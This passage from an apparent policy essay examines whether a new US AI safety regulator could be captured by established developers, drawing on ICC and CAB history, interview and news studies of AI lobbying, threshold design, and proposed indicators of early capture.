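Even an agency meant to help newcomers could have valuable favours to grant. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) proposes an independent expert agency that would make companies offer computing power and models to others on fair terms, so that the owners could not shut out competitors. Officials would then have to decide whether a price for computing power was fair, much as the ICC had to decide whether a railroad rate was reasonable. Both sides would stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from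 the decision. In this respect, the argument from history applies more strongly to the Brookings plan than to the FRONTIER Act.

### What is different about AI?

The main AI bills would not give a regulator control over prices, which the CAB had. Even if Plains Air had won its certificate, the CAB could have blocked its cheaper fare. Under these bills, a new AI company that met the safety rules could charge whatever it liked, and established developers could still undercut each other. This makes it much harder for a regulator to guarantee any company's income.

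Safety rules can still hurt small companies more than large ones. Suppose every developer has to pay $6 million a year for an outside assessment (the figures are invented). That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $60 million a year, but 0.1 per cent for one that takes in $6 billion. The larger company might support the rule partly for this reason. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, opponents of AI licensing, warned in a 2023 post for the Federalist Society that established companies would benefit from raising their rivals' costs.

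Congress can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way to decide which companies a law covers. A California bill that the governor vetoed set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the $60 million company would be too small to need a licensed verifier. The grandfather clauses of 1935 and 1938 instead spared companies that were already in business.

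But companies can also lobby over where a threshold is set. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's law so that it would cover fewer models. Financial regulation shows how easily such rules can change. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that US officials tightened their system for designating financial companies important enough to need extra supervision in 2023, then proposed partly reversing the change in 2026. Thresholds therefore make barriers against small rivals less likely but give large developers another way to escape supervision.

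The people at risk are different too. A shipper who paid too much under the ICC had a bill showing the charge, but someone killed by a weapon that an AI model helped to design may never have used the model. The developer's customers may want a quick release as much as the developer does, which leaves potential victims with nobody to represent them before the regulator. Capture is therefore more likely to produce lax rules than high prices, though it is no less likely to happen. It is also harder to detect, because anyone could compare a $44 air fare with a $22.50 one, but a strict regulator and a careless one may both go years without a catastrophe.

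Fast technical change could weaken any protection established developers obtained. Trucks weakened the railroads' protection, but in 1935 Congress extended regulation to trucks. If a newcomer found a way to build equally capable models with so little computing power that the law didn't cover them, established developers would ask Congress to extend the law. Like the railroads, they might have a real safety problem to point to. In the meantime, officials would depend on developers to tell them which rules were out of date.

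Foreign competition limits what a US regulator could do for the companies it favours. The ICC could keep an unlicensed trucker from hauling regulated freight between states, but no American agency can stop a Chinese company from training a model. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Chinese models already cost less than American ones and are close to them in ability. If regulation made American models expensive, many customers would switch to Chinese ones.

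The government could close that escape route by banning foreign models. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI recommended banning models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The security concern may have been sincere, but a ban would also have removed a cheap competitor. More often, companies cite foreign competition to argue for looser rules. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warn policymakers that regulation could cause the United States to lose an "AI arms race" with China.

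### What do AI companies lobby for?

The interviews by Wei and colleagues are the most direct evidence on this question. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table lists the six that came up most often.

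| Channel | Example | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Presenting a company's own safety policy as the model for a law | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university research, or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of how a model was trained | 9 |
| Status | Treating only people who build AI as experts on its risks | 7 |
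| Media capture | Paying for sponsored articles or hosting events with news outlets | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that this influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of them played it down. One said that developers had not yet made their products profitable. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is much weaker now that developers have millions of paying users. The second is still a good one, because the cost of training keeps out most newcomers regardless of the law.

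A third expert, a former congressional staffer, described something closer to the transport record. This expert thought large companies might want Congress to write their existing practices into law, so that they would spend little more while their competitors had to catch up.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy at the time, but this is only mildly reassuring because there was hardly any US law on general-purpose AI to capture. The sample was small and not random, and the counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it worked.

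*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later study of news reports, also found companies mostly resisting rules. It sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common involved shaping public debate, and breaking or stretching existing laws such as those on privacy and copyright. One of the most frequent justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers call the situation an emergency but did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and journalists tend to report the most striking cases.

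Anthropic's October draft fits this pattern because it would have let evaluators certify themselves. But a lax law can still hold back competitors. Dickinson describes how California's legislators rushed through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a ballot measure, using some language from lobbyists that softened the requirements. In its assessment, the state still expected compliance costs to fall disproportionately on small companies. The large platforms avoided a stricter law and could more easily afford to comply with the one that passed.

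### Would it be safer to have no agency?

Thierer and Chilson oppose a new AI agency for two main reasons. Every industry uses AI, so they think a single AI agency would duplicate the work of existing regulators, which already understand fields such as medicine or transport. They also argue that regulators of a single industry are the most prone to capture, partly because the agency and the industry both dislike disruption. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to the courts, which can apply long-standing laws on fraud and injury to new technology.

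The first objection is strong against an agency for every use of AI, but weaker against one that deals only with catastrophic risks from a few developers, since much of the same expertise would apply to each developer. The CAB's record supports the second objection, but the ICC oversaw several industries and still protected truckers. The problem with relying on the courts is that they mostly award damages after the harm has happened, and no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed thousands of people.

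Boehm (2024), in *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation*, used the ICC's history to argue against a proposed commission for online platforms. He wrote that the ICC was quickly captured by the interests it was supposed to control, but the railroads spent the 1890s fighting its orders in court, and the commission was still refusing them general rate increases in 1911. His description of trucking after 1935 fits the evidence much better.

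Rasser thinks private influence is worse without an agency. His example is the export-control order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off two models for all users. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The Commerce Department issued the order within about a day. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. One of the models was unavailable to the public for 18 days.

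Rasser calls a system in which untested corporate claims decide public outcomes "the very definition of capture". That goes too far by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires a consistent pattern rather than a single episode. Amazon's motive is also unclear, since it develops its own models but is a major investor in Anthropic. But Rasser is right that no established procedure required officials to have the claim checked first.

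The Cato Institute, which usually opposes new regulation, has published a commentary with a similar complaint. It argues that the executive branch can punish an AI company without publishing its reasons, meeting a fixed standard or allowing an appeal, and that this invites cronyism. It proposes limits on the government's power but no new agency.

Officials can evidently favour particular companies without a regulatory commission. There is a precedent in aviation, where the postmaster general encouraged large airlines to coordinate their bids for mail contracts before the CAB existed.

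Timothy Noah warns in the New Republic that leaving safety to the developers has its own dangers (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues think independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but there are already tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

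Rasser instead proposes an agency whose restrictions would lapse unless it confirmed the danger independently and explained its decision in writing. He would also give its leaders fixed terms and protect its funding. The fixed terms may do little good, because the President can probably now dismiss such officials at will. The written findings look more useful, because a court can review them.

### How could Congress reduce the risk?

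The transport record suggests several precautions. They are inferences from that history, and nobody has tested them on an AI regulator.

If a power has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to get it renewed. The CAB closed on time in 1984 partly because saving it would have taken a new law. But if every safety duty expired, developers could get rid of the rules by blocking a vote to renew them. Congress could instead put expiry dates on limits to state law and on the powers that incumbents are most likely to misuse, such as any power to approve models before release. Even these might not end on time, because Congress can extend them, as it did the subsidy for small-town flights.

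Rivals should be able to report a danger but not to delay a decision, as truckers and airlines could by filing protests. An AI regulator could refuse to hear evidence about lost business and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to block a model. The FRONTIER Act already does most of this.

Congress should also keep the office that judges safety apart from the one that promotes the industry. Congress gave both jobs to the CAB and, for decades, to the FAA. The Commerce Department, which would house the FRONTIER Act's regulator, already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. Mehta notes that the government refocused the center on standards and innovation in 2025, a change Mehta expects to interfere with any duty to collect safety reports.

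Licensing several assessors would stop any one of them from controlling who can release a model. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows up to five. To keep assessors from competing on leniency, the regulator could assign them and developers could pay into a common fund. A developer then couldn't reward a lenient assessor by rehiring it, although the regulator would need protection against pressure over the assignments.

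Finally, Congress should preserve some source of evidence independent of the federal regulator. Intrastate airlines outside the CAB's control supplied the best evidence against it, and a federal law that overrode all state rules could remove a similar comparison. The comparison would work differently for AI because developers usually sell the same model in every state, but state audit requirements could still provide one. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. If one of those auditors found a serious flaw in a model that a federal verifier had approved, the verifier would have to explain why it had missed the flaw. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably end those audits, while Trahan's revision might preserve them. Keeping them would require developers to pay for two reviews of the same model.

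### What would early capture look like?

Researchers could watch for both kinds of capture. The first three signs in this table would suggest that the regulator was protecting incumbents, and the others would suggest that it was becoming too lenient. Each could also have an innocent explanation.

| What to measure | Worrying result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to complete a developer's first assessment | Newcomers wait much longer than established companies did | Newcomers send in incomplete records |
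| Cost of compliance as a share of revenue | It rises for small companies but not for large ones | Small companies are building riskier models |
| Prices paid for companies that hold a licence or approval | Buyers pay mainly for the licence | Buyers want the staff or the software |
| Safety recommendations that developers decline | The share rises and nothing happens to the developers | The recommendations were impractical |
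| Disputes in which managers overrule specialists | Nearly all the decisions favour developers | The specialists were too cautious |
| Changes between a draft rule and the final one | They match requests that only developers made | Developers found real mistakes |

The third sign is the price of an AI company's regulatory approval, the equivalent of the price of a trucking certificate. This sign would be most useful if the regulator could refuse approval, because nobody will pay much for a registration that every company can get.

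To check for the last sign, researchers would have to compare the texts of the rules. Counting how often an agency cites a company's comments would be misleading, because agencies often cite comments without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The amount of outside testing is another possible measure, but a simple count of hours would reward companies for letting evaluators do shallow work. Mehta proposes a weighted total:

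Weighted hours = Σ (hours × independence × access)

Independence is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Access is 1 for an evaluator who can examine the model's internal workings, and 0.2 for one who can only send it questions and read the answers. Mehta describes these access weights as placeholders. Suppose fully independent evaluators spend 1,000 hours on a model one year with question-and-answer access, and 300 hours the next year with full access. The hours fall by 70 per cent, but the weighted total rises from 200 to 300. If the weighted total kept falling while models became more capable, that would be a reason to suspect oversight was weakening.

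None of these measures would prove capture on its own. They would mean little without earlier figures for comparison, so researchers should begin collecting those figures before a regulator starts work. Levine did not draw attention to California's cheap air fares until 1965, twenty-seven years after Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act.
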